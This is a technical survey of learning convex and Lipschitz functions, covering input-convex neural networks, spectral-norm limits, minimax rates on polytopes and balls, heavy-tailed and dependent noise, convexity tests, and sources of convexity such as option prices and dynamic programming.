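Dropping either restriction can break convexity. A weight of −1 on the convex unit max(0, x) gives −max(0, x), which bends downwards. The activation max(0, −u) is convex but decreasing, and applying it to |x| − 1 gives a tent, which is not convex. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* that the first layer's activation may be decreasing, because its argument is affine.

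The direct connections allow the network to represent any maximum of affine functions. If h is the maximum of the planes so far and ℓ is the next plane, then

max(h, ℓ) = ℓ + max(0, h − ℓ).

The right-hand side has a weight of +1 on h, and everything else in it is affine, so one more layer can add one more plane. A network for 1,000 planes built this way would need about 1,000 layers. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that smaller input-convex networks sometimes cannot do the job even when ordinary networks of the same size can. With r₁ = max(0, x₁) and r₂ = max(0, x₂), its example is

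f(x) = max(0, −r₁ + r₂ − 1) + max(0, 2r₁ + r₂ − 1/2).

This takes two hidden layers of two units. When x₂ is large, the weight of −1 on r₁ makes the first term bend downwards as x₁ passes 0, but the second term bends upwards twice as much, so the sum is convex. No input-convex network with two layers of two units can compute it. The restriction on the weights therefore excludes all non-convex functions and also some convex ones that an unrestricted network of the same size can compute.

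A network can also be convex in only some of its inputs. In *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026), a network predicts a power system's later operating costs, and its prediction is convex in the decisions about generators when the other inputs are held fixed.

### Training under the constraint

The usual way to keep the weights nonnegative is to set any negative ones to zero after each training step. This undoes part of the step and can slow learning, and Liu and colleagues sometimes compensate with a higher learning rate. In their experiments, training took 18 to 49 per cent longer than for ordinary networks of the same size.

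The usual starting values for weights are also unsuitable when the weights must be nonnegative. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs of about 1 and weights of size 0.1. If the signs of the weights are random, the sum is typically about 1 in size, because most terms cancel. If all the weights are positive, the sum is about 10, and the growth repeats in every layer. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, derive starting values that account for this. Networks initialised this way learned faster, predicted better on new data, and did not need direct connections from the input to later layers.

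Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, have a similar problem. They normally use activations like tanh, which keep values bounded but are not convex. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) replaces tanh with ReLU to make the network convex in a vehicle's trajectory. To keep training stable, it initializes the weights to the identity matrix and caps the size of the gradients.

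### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues trained convex and ordinary networks of equal size on the same data to predict how palatable a food aid package is, as measured by a score, from the quantities of 25 foods in it. They used 4,000 samples for training and 1,000 for validation. A preliminary check suggested that the score was roughly concave, so they trained the convex networks on its negative. The table gives the mean squared error on the validation data, in units of 0.0001.

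| Hidden layers and units in each | Convex network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 10 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 layers of 10 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 layers of 50 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| 3 layers of 50 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 7.8 | 6.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that requiring convexity causes essentially no loss of accuracy on this problem. The average errors of the two kinds of network are within 4 per cent of each other, but the ordinary network was more accurate in four of the six pairs, and the best ordinary network had an error about 20 per cent lower than the best convex one. All these errors are small, equivalent to about 0.03 on a scale where an acceptable package must score at least 0.5. The results show no sign that convexity improved prediction.

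The convex networks made it much easier to find the cheapest acceptable package. To include an ordinary ReLU network in such a problem, a solver needs a yes/no variable for every unit. With a convex network, the solver can replace z = max(0, u) with the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ u. All later weights are nonnegative, so raising z above its true value can only raise the network's output, which doesn't help the solver when the problem calls for a low output. With three layers of 100 units, two leading solvers found no acceptable package within an hour using the ordinary network, while the specialised algorithm of Liu and colleagues found the cheapest one in less than a tenth of a second using the convex network.

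In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), an input-convex network with two inputs had a mean absolute error of 0.054 over five training runs, compared with 0.041 for an unconstrained network. However, 38 per cent of the curvature values checked in the unconstrained network were negative, so it was not convex. The paper's own method, which enforces convexity during training without restricting the architecture, had an error of 0.042 and no violations at the points checked. A convex function could therefore fit almost as well as the unconstrained network, and the input-convex network's larger error came from either its architecture or its training.

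Requiring convexity can also reduce accuracy when it is imposed in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues trained input-convex networks on 78,840 samples to predict whether a power grid would be stable, then used them when choosing which generators to run. The accepted operating points form a convex set if the network's output must stay below a threshold, but if it must stay above one, the rejected points form a convex set instead. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, the second version was only about 90 per cent accurate.

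To make up for its errors, they had to set a more cautious threshold. The resulting schedules cost $12.6 million on average and still left the grid unstable in 2.5 per cent of time periods. The first version's schedules cost $10.4 million on average and left it unstable in none. Part of the extra cost came from the optimisation, which can stop at a poor solution when the accepted set is not convex.

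### Outside the training region

Convexity constrains a function even far from the training samples, whereas an ordinary network that is accurate on the training region may be inaccurate outside it. Huang, Grinspun and Chang (2025), in *Odd-DC*, trained an ordinary network and a convex one on x² + y² within a disc of radius 2. Outside the disc, the ordinary network oscillated, while the convex one kept rising smoothly.

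The tangent inequality explains the difference. At radius 2 the true function equals 4 and has slope 4, so a convex fit that is accurate there must keep rising and reach at least about 12 at radius 4, where the true value is 16. But convexity gives only a lower limit outside the data, so the fit can still rise much too steeply.

Their main application is simulating soft objects, where a network maps a few numbers q to the shape of a deformed object. Pushing an object the opposite way usually produces roughly the opposite deformation, which a convex function can represent only if it is affine. They therefore use g(q) − g(−q), where g is an input-convex network. They trained on one deformation of each object and tested in more than 50 cases. The table gives the average percentage deviation from the correct shape.

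| Test | Ordinary network | Convex-based network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformation used in training | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Stronger stretching | 4.80 | 3.26 | 3.31 |
| Compression, not used in training | 22.38 | 14.07 | 13.51 |

The convex-based network did better than the ordinary one on the new deformations. The linear method did about as well as the convex-based network, but needed more values to describe each shape and took more than twice as long to compute it. When all methods used the same number of values, the ordinary network reproduced the training shapes more accurately than the convex-based one for eight of nine objects, with errors two to five times smaller.

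The experiment cannot separate the effect of convexity from that of symmetry, because the formula imposes both. The difference of two convex functions need not be convex, and such differences can approximate any continuous function on the cube. So much of the improvement on new deformations may come from the symmetry, since predictions under compression depend on it especially strongly when the training data contain only stretching.

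### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

The spectral norm of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, so a layer that multiplies its input by W stretches distances by at most that factor. ReLU does not increase distances. The Lipschitz constant of a network built from these layers is therefore at most the product of their spectral norms, so limiting each norm also limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

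This bound can be very loose. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of the norms is 100, but together the layers change nothing and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes, so no fast method is likely to exist. Researchers have designed layers that give tighter bounds.

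Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, nevertheless found the simple product more effective in training than four such designs. They trained networks to compress and restore images without increasing distances, and their own design had the lowest error at every degree of compression tested. It replaces each ReLU with the pair (cos u, sin u). This pair changes at rate 1 for every u, whereas ReLU is flat for negative u, so the pair uses more of the steepness that the limit allows.

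The loss of accuracy depends on how strict the limit is and on the data. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares ways of capping the norms in a simple network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Several methods came within 1 per cent of the usual accuracy with a much lower Lipschitz bound. Two networks each classified about 45 per cent of the images correctly, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. An attacker had to make larger changes to the images to mislead the network with the lower bound. Since 7,618.8 is only an upper limit, the true difference in steepness may be much smaller than the factor of 500 between the bounds.

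*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* instead compares each image with random neighbours during training and penalises outputs that differ by more than L times the distance between the images. Making the penalty 100 times as heavy reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on handwritten digits, 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 points on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs. The penalty does not guarantee that the network is L-Lipschitz, because it applies only to the pairs compared.

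In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), accuracy also varied more between training methods on harder data. It ranged from 97.3 to 99 per cent on handwritten digits and from 77 to 83 per cent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it ranged from 35.5 to 66 per cent, and one method was infeasible.

These experiments provide little evidence about the rate for Lipschitz functions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and at the rate n^(−2/(d+2)) doubling the number of images would reduce the squared error by less than 0.05 per cent. If networks learn from 50,000 images, it must be because images have other regularities, such as a low intrinsic dimension, and the Lipschitz constraint at most helps.

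### Observed and predicted slopes

One can test a rate directly by plotting log error against log n and comparing the slope with the predicted exponent. Few experiments do this for convex or Lipschitz functions of several inputs, and those that do are weak tests.

One reason is that the predicted slopes are similar. With eight inputs, the squared error should fall like n^(−1/3) for the best convex method and like n^(−1/4) for convex least squares. Going from 256 to 2,048 samples, as Balázs and colleagues did, multiplies the first by 0.50 and the second by 0.59. Random variation or a logarithmic factor could easily hide this difference. Even a thousandfold increase in n would separate the two by a factor of only 1.8, and full least squares is too slow for samples of that size.

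Hannah and Dunson fitted slopes to the root error of their method for up to 10,000 samples. Doubling these slopes gives the slopes for the squared error. The table compares the doubled slopes with the exponents for Lipschitz and convex functions, calculated first from the number of inputs and then from the number of directions in which f varies.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
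| Observed, two versions of the method | −0.40 and −0.45 | −0.58 and −0.59 |
| Lipschitz rate, all inputs | −0.29 (d = 5) | −0.17 (d = 10) |
| Lipschitz rate, relevant directions | −0.40 (d = 3) | −0.67 (d = 1) |
| Convex rate, all inputs | −0.44 (d = 5) | −0.29 (d = 10) |
| Convex rate, relevant directions | −0.57 (d = 3) | −0.80 (d = 1) |

They compared their slopes only with the Lipschitz exponents and concluded that the method adapts to the number of relevant directions. The second function supports this, since its error fell much faster than either rate for ten inputs. But for the first function, the convex rate for all five inputs fits the data equally well. The errors they list for that function also fall from 1.59 at 100 samples to 0.045 at 10,000, a slope of about −0.77, which is steeper than all four rates in its column. The fitted slopes are therefore doubtful evidence for any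 of these rates.

With one input, slopes are easier to measure. *On Univariate Convex Regression* (2016) plots the error of least squares at x = 1/2 for 30 sample sizes, with 200 simulated data sets for each. Its theorems predict a slope of −4/9 for one function and −1/2 for another. The experiments measure the error only at this point, where the experimenters chose the shape of f, so they do not test the average error over the interval or the error for the worst function in the class.

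A method can have a lower error on a benchmark than another and still have a worse rate. For example, a squared error of n^(−1/4) falls more slowly than one of 10·n^(−1/2), but it is smaller for every sample size below 10,000, which covers nearly all the simulations described above.

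## Whether applied problems meet the conditions

In a simulation, the experimenter can choose a convex f, independent samples and normal noise. Analysts working with real data have to find out which of these conditions hold and how much accuracy they lose when one fails.

### The shape of the domain

For convex functions with bounded values, the minimax rate depends on the shape of the region the inputs fill. Han and Wellner (2016), in *Multivariate Convex Regression*, compared polytopes, such as a cube, with smooth regions, such as a ball, for inputs spread roughly evenly. The rate is n^(−4/(d+4)) on a polytope and n^(−2/(d+1)) on a smooth region, apart from a possible logarithmic factor for two inputs. The rate on a smooth region is also the rate for Lipschitz functions of d − 1 inputs, so convexity helps much less on a ball than on a cube. The table gives the number of samples needed for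 a squared error of 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| Number of inputs d | Bounded convex, polytope | Bounded convex, ball | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 3,200 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | about 32,000 | 10^6 | 10^7 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 10^11 | 10^12 |

Convex functions are hard to learn on the ball because they can be steep near the edge, like the functions on the disc that can take any pattern of zeros and ones. A cap of depth h cut from a ball of radius 1 is about √h wide, so its volume is of order h^((d+1)/2), and about h^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit side by side around the ball. A convex function can rise steeply in any selection of these caps and be 0 everywhere else. If h is of order n^(−2/(d+1)), each cap contains about one sample, and noise with σ = 1 hides whether f rises there. The caps together fill a fraction of the ball of order h, so the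 squared error is of order n^(−2/(d+1)).

Fewer separate caps fit in a cube than in a ball, because a cube's sides are flat. About 187 fit around a disc if each covers a millionth of its area, while the corresponding construction on the unit square fits only nine points when each region covers half a millionth. But a polytope with many faces is not much easier to learn on than a ball until the sample is large. Han and Wellner's upper bound for a polytope made of k simplices is of order (k/n)^(4/(d+4)), where n is the sample size and d the dimension, so the bound for 1,000 simplices and a million samples is the same as for one simplex and 1,000 samples.

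A limit on steepness removes the problem. If f cannot be steeper than 1, it can rise by at most h in a cap of depth h. Repeating the calculation with this height gives an error of order n^(−6/(d+5)), which is smaller than the n^(−4/(d+4)) caused by bumps inside the region. Han and Wellner construct estimators that reach n^(−4/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors, for convex Lipschitz functions on regions of any shape. They doubt that least squares would reach this rate with only a bound on its values, because its estimate can be extremely steep near the edge.

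Bounded least squares reaches the minimax rate for bounded convex functions on a ball with any number of inputs, but on a polytope it is suboptimal with five or more inputs. Kur and colleagues suggest that it is optimal on the ball because the hardest functions there are nearly 0 or 1 on each cap, so the difficulty is in finding a set, as it is for monotone functions. Its worst-case error is still larger on the ball, at n^(−2/(d+1)) compared with n^(−2/d) on a polytope.

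When an engineer varies settings independently within limits, the data fill a box, where the faster rate holds. Measurements that vary together, such as people's heights and weights, usually form a rounded cloud. For such data, it is safer to limit the steepness of the estimate as well as its values.

### Where the sample points lie

Badly placed sample points can make convexity almost useless, even with one input. Suppose the points are −1/10, −1/100, −1/1000 and so on. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the slope between neighbouring points never decreases as long as each rise in f is at least a tenth of the previous one. Almost any steadily increasing sequence of values therefore fits some convex function, so assuming convexity adds very little to assuming monotonicity.

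*Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (Bellec, 2015) uses this idea to prove that, for some placements of the sample points, no estimator of a convex function can beat n^(−2/3), the rate for monotone functions. With evenly spaced points the rate is n^(−4/5). If constants are set to 1, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 samples at the first rate and about 316 at the second. The rate cannot be much worse than n^(−2/3), because every convex function first falls and then rises, and least squares learns functions of that shape at this rate.

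Such extreme spacing rarely occurs in practice. If each gap is a tenth of the one before, the thousandth point is at −10^(−1000), which is far too close to zero for a computer's standard number format to represent. Researchers often space doses or delays by a constant factor, but they usually choose only a few values.

Bellec also shows that convex least squares keeps its advantage on simple functions wherever the points lie. If f has q affine pieces, the expected squared error at the sample points is at most

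8σ²·q·log(en/q)/n.

The proof uses the fact that a convex function minus a straight line is still convex, so on each straight piece of f, the difference between the estimate and f falls and then rises. It is therefore enough to know how closely a monotone fit follows the noise. When f is constant, the expected squared error of the best monotone fit is exactly σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, or about 0.0075σ² for 1,000 samples.

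With several inputs, the points also have to reach every part of the domain. *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimation of a Multivariate Convex Regression Function* (2010) studies points chosen in advance. It assumes that the share of points in each box inside the domain approaches a positive limit, and that the noise has the same finite variance everywhere. Under such conditions, convex least squares converges to f in the interior of the domain. A shop that has never charged more than £10 has no points at higher prices, so it does not meet the first condition there.

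### Dependent samples and heavy-tailed noise

Most of the theorems assume that the noise in each sample is independent. Daily sales figures can violate this assumption, since bad weather lowers sales for several days. If the dependence fades quickly, averaging still reduces the noise at the usual rate. If it fades very slowly, the standard error of an average of m outputs may shrink only like m^(−a/2) for some a below 1, instead of m^(−1/2). With a = 1/2, averaging 10,000 outputs then reduces the noise only as much as averaging 100 independent ones.

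*A general asymptotic scheme for inference under order restrictions* derives how dependence between samples affects estimates of a monotone function at a single point. The error shrinks like n^(−1/3) for independent samples and for quickly fading dependence, and like n^(−a/(2+a)) for slowly fading dependence, apart from slowly varying factors. With a = 1/2, halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of eight. The paper also derives limit distributions for an estimator of a convex function under both kinds of dependence. Balancing noise against curvature in the same way suggests an error of n^(−2/9) for a = 1/2, compared with n^(−2/5) for independent samples.

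*Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (2024) analyses convex least squares with several inputs and bounded values. Under its conditions on how fast the dependence between samples fades, the squared error on polytopes is of order n^(−2/d), which matches the estimator's rate with independent samples when d is five or more. On smooth regions the order is n^(−2/(d+1+2/γ)), where a larger γ means the dependence fades faster. With ten inputs and γ = 2, reaching a squared error of 0.01 on a smooth region takes ten times as many samples as it would with independent data.

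Another common problem is occasional very large noise. Suppose f is 0 everywhere and the outputs at 1,000 sample points are all close to 0, except for an output of 100 at the leftmost point. A convex function can rise steeply at the very end, so least squares fits the outlier exactly, and the average squared error at the sample points is about 10. The same output in the middle would increase the error much less, because a convex function could not rise to meet it without also being high at every point on one side.

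Statisticians describe how often such outliers occur by the moments of the noise. The noise has p finite moments if the average of |noise|^p is finite. Han and Wellner (2017), in *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors*, consider classes whose entropy is of order ε^(−v) with v below 2, and noise that is independent of the inputs. They show that the root error of least squares is at most of the order of the larger of

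n^(−1/(2+v)) and n^(−1/2 + 1/(2p)).

The first expression is the rate with normal noise, and it is the larger of the two if p ≥ 1 + 2/v. Bounded convex functions on a polytope have v = d/2, so the noise must have a finite moment of order 5 with one input, 3 with two and 7/3 with three. If the noise has only a finite variance, p is 2 and the bound on the squared error is n^(−1/2) with one, two or three inputs.

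Han and Wellner prove that no theorem using only the entropy of the class can improve on this result, but better results hold for some particular classes. According to *On Least Squares Estimation under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2019), three moments are enough for convex functions of one input, up to logarithmic factors, and the size of the noise may vary with the input.

Baraud and Maillard (2025), in *Estimating a regression function under possible heteroscedastic and heavy-tailed errors*, propose an alternative to least squares that tolerates worse noise, including noise with infinite variance. They measure the error by its absolute size. For convex functions on an interval, their estimator adapts to simple functions much as least squares does. In some cases its error falls almost as fast as if f had a known formula, while the least squares estimate does not converge to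 f at all.

Takatsu and colleagues use a median of means to choose between estimates. They divide the held-out samples into groups, average the errors within each group and take the median of the averages. A few outliers can spoil only a few groups, so they hardly affect the median. This lets their estimates of Lipschitz functions of one input reach the usual n^(−2/3) rate even when the noise has only a finite variance.

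### When the true function is not convex

Suppose f(x) = −x² on [−1, 1], the inputs are uniform, and the learner wrongly assumes that f is convex. The best convex fit is the constant −1/3. To see this, take any convex function g. Averaging g(x) and g(−x) gives a convex function that is no further from f, because f is symmetric, so we can assume that g is symmetric too. Then g never decreases as |x| grows, whereas f always does, and so their covariance cannot be positive. The expected squared gap between them is

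(E[g] − E[f])² + Var(g) + Var(f) − 2·Cov(g, f),

which is at least Var(f). The constant E[f] = −1/3 attains this minimum. Its squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, and no amount of data can reduce it. A method for Lipschitz functions has a slower rate but no such limit. With constants set to 1, its error of n^(−2/3) falls below 4/45 after 38 samples.

Agnostic guarantees still apply here, but they only promise that the estimate will be nearly as good as the constant −1/3. In Bellec's version, the expected squared error of least squares at the sample points is at most

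‖g − f‖² + 8σ²·q·log(en/q)/n

for every convex g with q affine pieces, where ‖g − f‖² is the average squared gap at the sample points. The constant has one piece, so with σ = 1 and 10,000 evenly spaced points the bound is 0.089 + 0.008.

The bound is useful because the coefficient of ‖g − f‖² is 1. If it were 6, as in an older bound for monotone functions, the bound would guarantee only that the error is at most 0.53, which is worse than the error of 0.2 from always answering 0.

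How much the learner loses by assuming convexity depends on the distance from f to the nearest convex function, not on how often f curves downwards. For example, x² + 0.05·sin(100x) curves downwards on about half of [−1, 1], but its squared distance from the convex function x² is only about 0.00125. Assuming convexity therefore does little harm here unless the learner needs a smaller error than that.

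If the slope of f is L-Lipschitz, the learner can still use convex regression, as described above for smooth functions, by adding Lx²/2 to the outputs, fitting a convex function, and subtracting Lx²/2 from the fit. When L is unknown, the learner can use a general procedure from Takatsu and colleagues. It makes such a fit for each candidate L on one part of the sample and keeps the L whose estimate has the smallest error on the other part. When f(x) = −x², choosing L = 2 turns the problem into learning the constant 0, which is one of the easiest cases for convex regression.

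### Testing whether a function is convex

A simple check is to fit a convex model and an unrestricted one and compare their errors on held-out data, as Liu and colleagues did with the palatability of food packages. If the convex model is clearly worse, f is probably not convex. If the errors are similar, f may be convex, or there may be too little data to tell.

Ferreira Pinto and colleagues give two tests for convexity with proven guarantees. Both use noise-free samples of an L-Lipschitz function f with standard normal inputs. In both, f's distance from convexity is its root mean squared distance to the nearest convex L-Lipschitz function.

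The two-sided test can make mistakes in either direction. With d^(O(L²/ε²)) samples, it accepts f with probability 0.9 if f's distance from the nearest convex function is at most a chosen ε₀, and rejects f with probability 0.9 if that distance is at least ε₀ + ε. The test uses an agnostic learner that always returns a convex function. This function is close to f if f is nearly convex and cannot be close to f if f is far from convex, so the test only has to estimate the distance between f and the learner's function.

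The one-sided test never rejects a convex function. It rejects f only if it finds a sample point where f is higher than a weighted average of its values at surrounding sample points, which cannot happen if f is convex. If f is at least ε from every convex function, the test finds such a point with probability 0.9, using O(√d·L/ε)^d samples. The table compares the two sample sizes with L and all constants set to 1.

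| Number of inputs d | ε | Two-sided, d^(1/ε²) | One-sided, (√d/ε)^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10^30 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10^100 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10^8 | 10^130 |

The one-sided test rejects only when a violation is certain, so it needs sample points that lie between others to compare. Random points in high dimensions rarely do, which is why the test needs so many samples. When the data are noisy, one output above the average of its neighbours may be due to chance, so a test cannot establish a violation with certainty.

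Testing whether f is convex, like learning f, requires some limit on f, because a finite sample can miss a narrow spike that takes f far from every convex function. A Lipschitz bound excludes such spikes. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues also cite earlier tests for functions with values between 0 and 1 and no limit on steepness. Even though the tester can choose the points in these tests, the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

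Having a formula for f does not always settle the matter. Deciding whether a polynomial of degree 4 is convex, for example, is NP-hard.

### Inputs outside the data

The guarantees on squared error hold for new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If new inputs come from a different distribution that makes no region more than five times as likely, the squared error grows at most fivefold. The guarantees don't cover regions where the original distribution had zero probability, and there the learner can use only what the function class implies about f.

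A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function can rise or fall from its known values. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 3, then f(2) is between −2 and 4. If f is convex but has no Lipschitz bound, f(2) is at least 2, because the slope cannot decrease, but there is no upper limit. If f is both convex and 3-Lipschitz, f(2) is between 2 and 4.

When a convex function has several inputs, its known values may not even provide a lower limit at a new point. If we know f at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), we have a lower limit at (2, 0), because (1, 0) is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 0). But we have none at (1, 1), because that point and the three known ones are the corners of a square, and a convex function can take any four values there.

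When there are many inputs, most new points fall outside the sample's convex hull, the region that the sample surrounds, even if they come from the same distribution. By the argument of Hinrichs and colleagues, the convex hull of 1,000 points in a cube with 200 inputs contains at most about 0.1 per cent of the cube. Predictions outside the hull have to rely on a limit on the function's steepness or on the guarantee for the average error.

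Noise makes even the lower limit unreliable. Near the edge of the data, the limit depends on the slope between the last few sample points, and noise can greatly distort that slope if the points are close together. Fitting many points reduces this error, but fewer samples help near the edge than in the middle.

### Where convexity comes from

Senapati and Blanchet list several sources of convexity in applications, including option pricing, production, consumer choice and dynamic programming. Convexity follows from more basic facts in some of these cases and is assumed in others.

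Convexity is best justified for the price of a call option as a function of its strike price. A call gives its owner the right to buy a share at the strike price on a certain date. Suppose calls with strike prices of £95, £100 and £105 cost £8, £5.50 and £2.50. A trader who buys the first and the third and sells two of the second receives 50p. The combination pays £5 if the share ends at £100, less if it ends elsewhere between £95 and £105, and nothing otherwise, so the trader makes a riskless profit. Traders would exploit this until the middle price was no higher than the average of the other two, as convexity requires.

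A similar argument shows that if interest rates are not negative, the option price cannot fall by more than £1 when the strike price rises by £1. So the curve is convex, with one input and a known Lipschitz constant of 1. Any three quotes provide a test of convexity, but quotes recorded at different times may fail it. Small violations can also persist because of trading costs. If buying or selling an option costs 10p, the four trades above cost 40p and leave a profit of only 10p.

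A production function is concave if firms can combine methods. A factory that uses one method for half the year and another for the other half gets the average of the two outputs from the average of the two inputs, so the best possible output from those average inputs is at least as high. The argument fails if production has to reach a minimum scale. For example, a plant that produces nothing with its first ten workers and one unit a day for each further worker has a convex production function. Factory data provide only a weak test of concavity, because a factory that produces less than a mixture of others may just be badly run.

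Utility functions are harder to test, because economists observe what people buy and not how much they like it. Suppose a consumer buys the bundle x_i when prices are p_i. Afriat proved in 1967 that if any utility function explains all the purchases, apart from trivial ones under which the consumer never wants more, then there are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i such that

U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j) for all i and j.

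These are the inequalities of convex least squares with the direction reversed and slopes proportional to the prices. The minimum of the planes on the right is a concave utility function that explains the same purchases. A finite set of such purchases therefore cannot show that a consumer's utility is not concave, so assuming concavity adds no restriction on the purchases. The data can test whether the consumer's choices are consistent with each other. Hal Varian ran this test on American consumption data in 1982 and found no violations, but the test was weak because incomes had risen so much that people could usually afford everything they had bought in earlier years.

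In dynamic programming, the value function gives the lowest possible future cost from each state, such as each level of stock in a warehouse. It is convex if costs are convex and the average of two feasible plans is always feasible. The average of the best plans from two stock levels is then feasible from the average stock level and costs no more than the average of their costs. The best plan from the average stock level costs no more than this averaged plan, so the value function is convex. Senapati and Blanchet likewise note that convexity often follows from assumptions about costs and how the state changes.

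This argument fails when there are fixed charges. Suppose a shop can pay £20 for each missing item or £100 for a delivery of any size. The cost of being u items short is the smaller of 20u and 100, so it is £100 for both five and ten items. Convexity would require the cost for five to be at most £50, the average of the costs for none and ten. Yes/no decisions, such as whether to start a generator, cause the same problem. An analyst with a simulator can check for it by comparing the cost at the midpoint between two states with the average of the costs at those states, using the same random events in all three runs.

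A Lipschitz constant L is rarely available from theory, apart from cases like the option price. With exact data, the steepest slope between two sample points is only a lower bound on L, because f may be steeper between them. With noisy data, this slope can be far higher than L, because noise distorts the slopes between nearby points. Methods that use held-out data to choose how steep the fitted function can be, or that penalize steepness, don't require knowing L.

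### Ordinary trained networks

An ordinary neural network is not constrained to be convex in its inputs, and training it on data from a convex function does not guarantee that it will be convex. In one of the experiments above, an unconstrained network predicted well but was not convex.

Every ReLU network with fixed weights is Lipschitz for some constant, because it consists of finitely many affine pieces. But the guarantees for Lipschitz functions need a constant fixed before training, and the constant of an unconstrained network can grow as large as fitting the data requires. The class of all unconstrained networks is universal, so the no-free-lunch bound applies to it, even though very large networks trained by gradient descent are consistent.

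One can also treat a trained network as the unknown function f and ask how many of its outputs would be enough to predict the others. The theorem for normally distributed inputs then gives a sample size of order d^(L²/ε²), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The image classifiers described above had 3,072 inputs, and the smaller of the two upper bounds on L was 15.2. With ε = 1 and the theorem's unspecified constants set to 1, this gives about 10^800 samples. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than 15.2.

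Fresh test data can still show how large a network's average error is, as they can for any other estimate.
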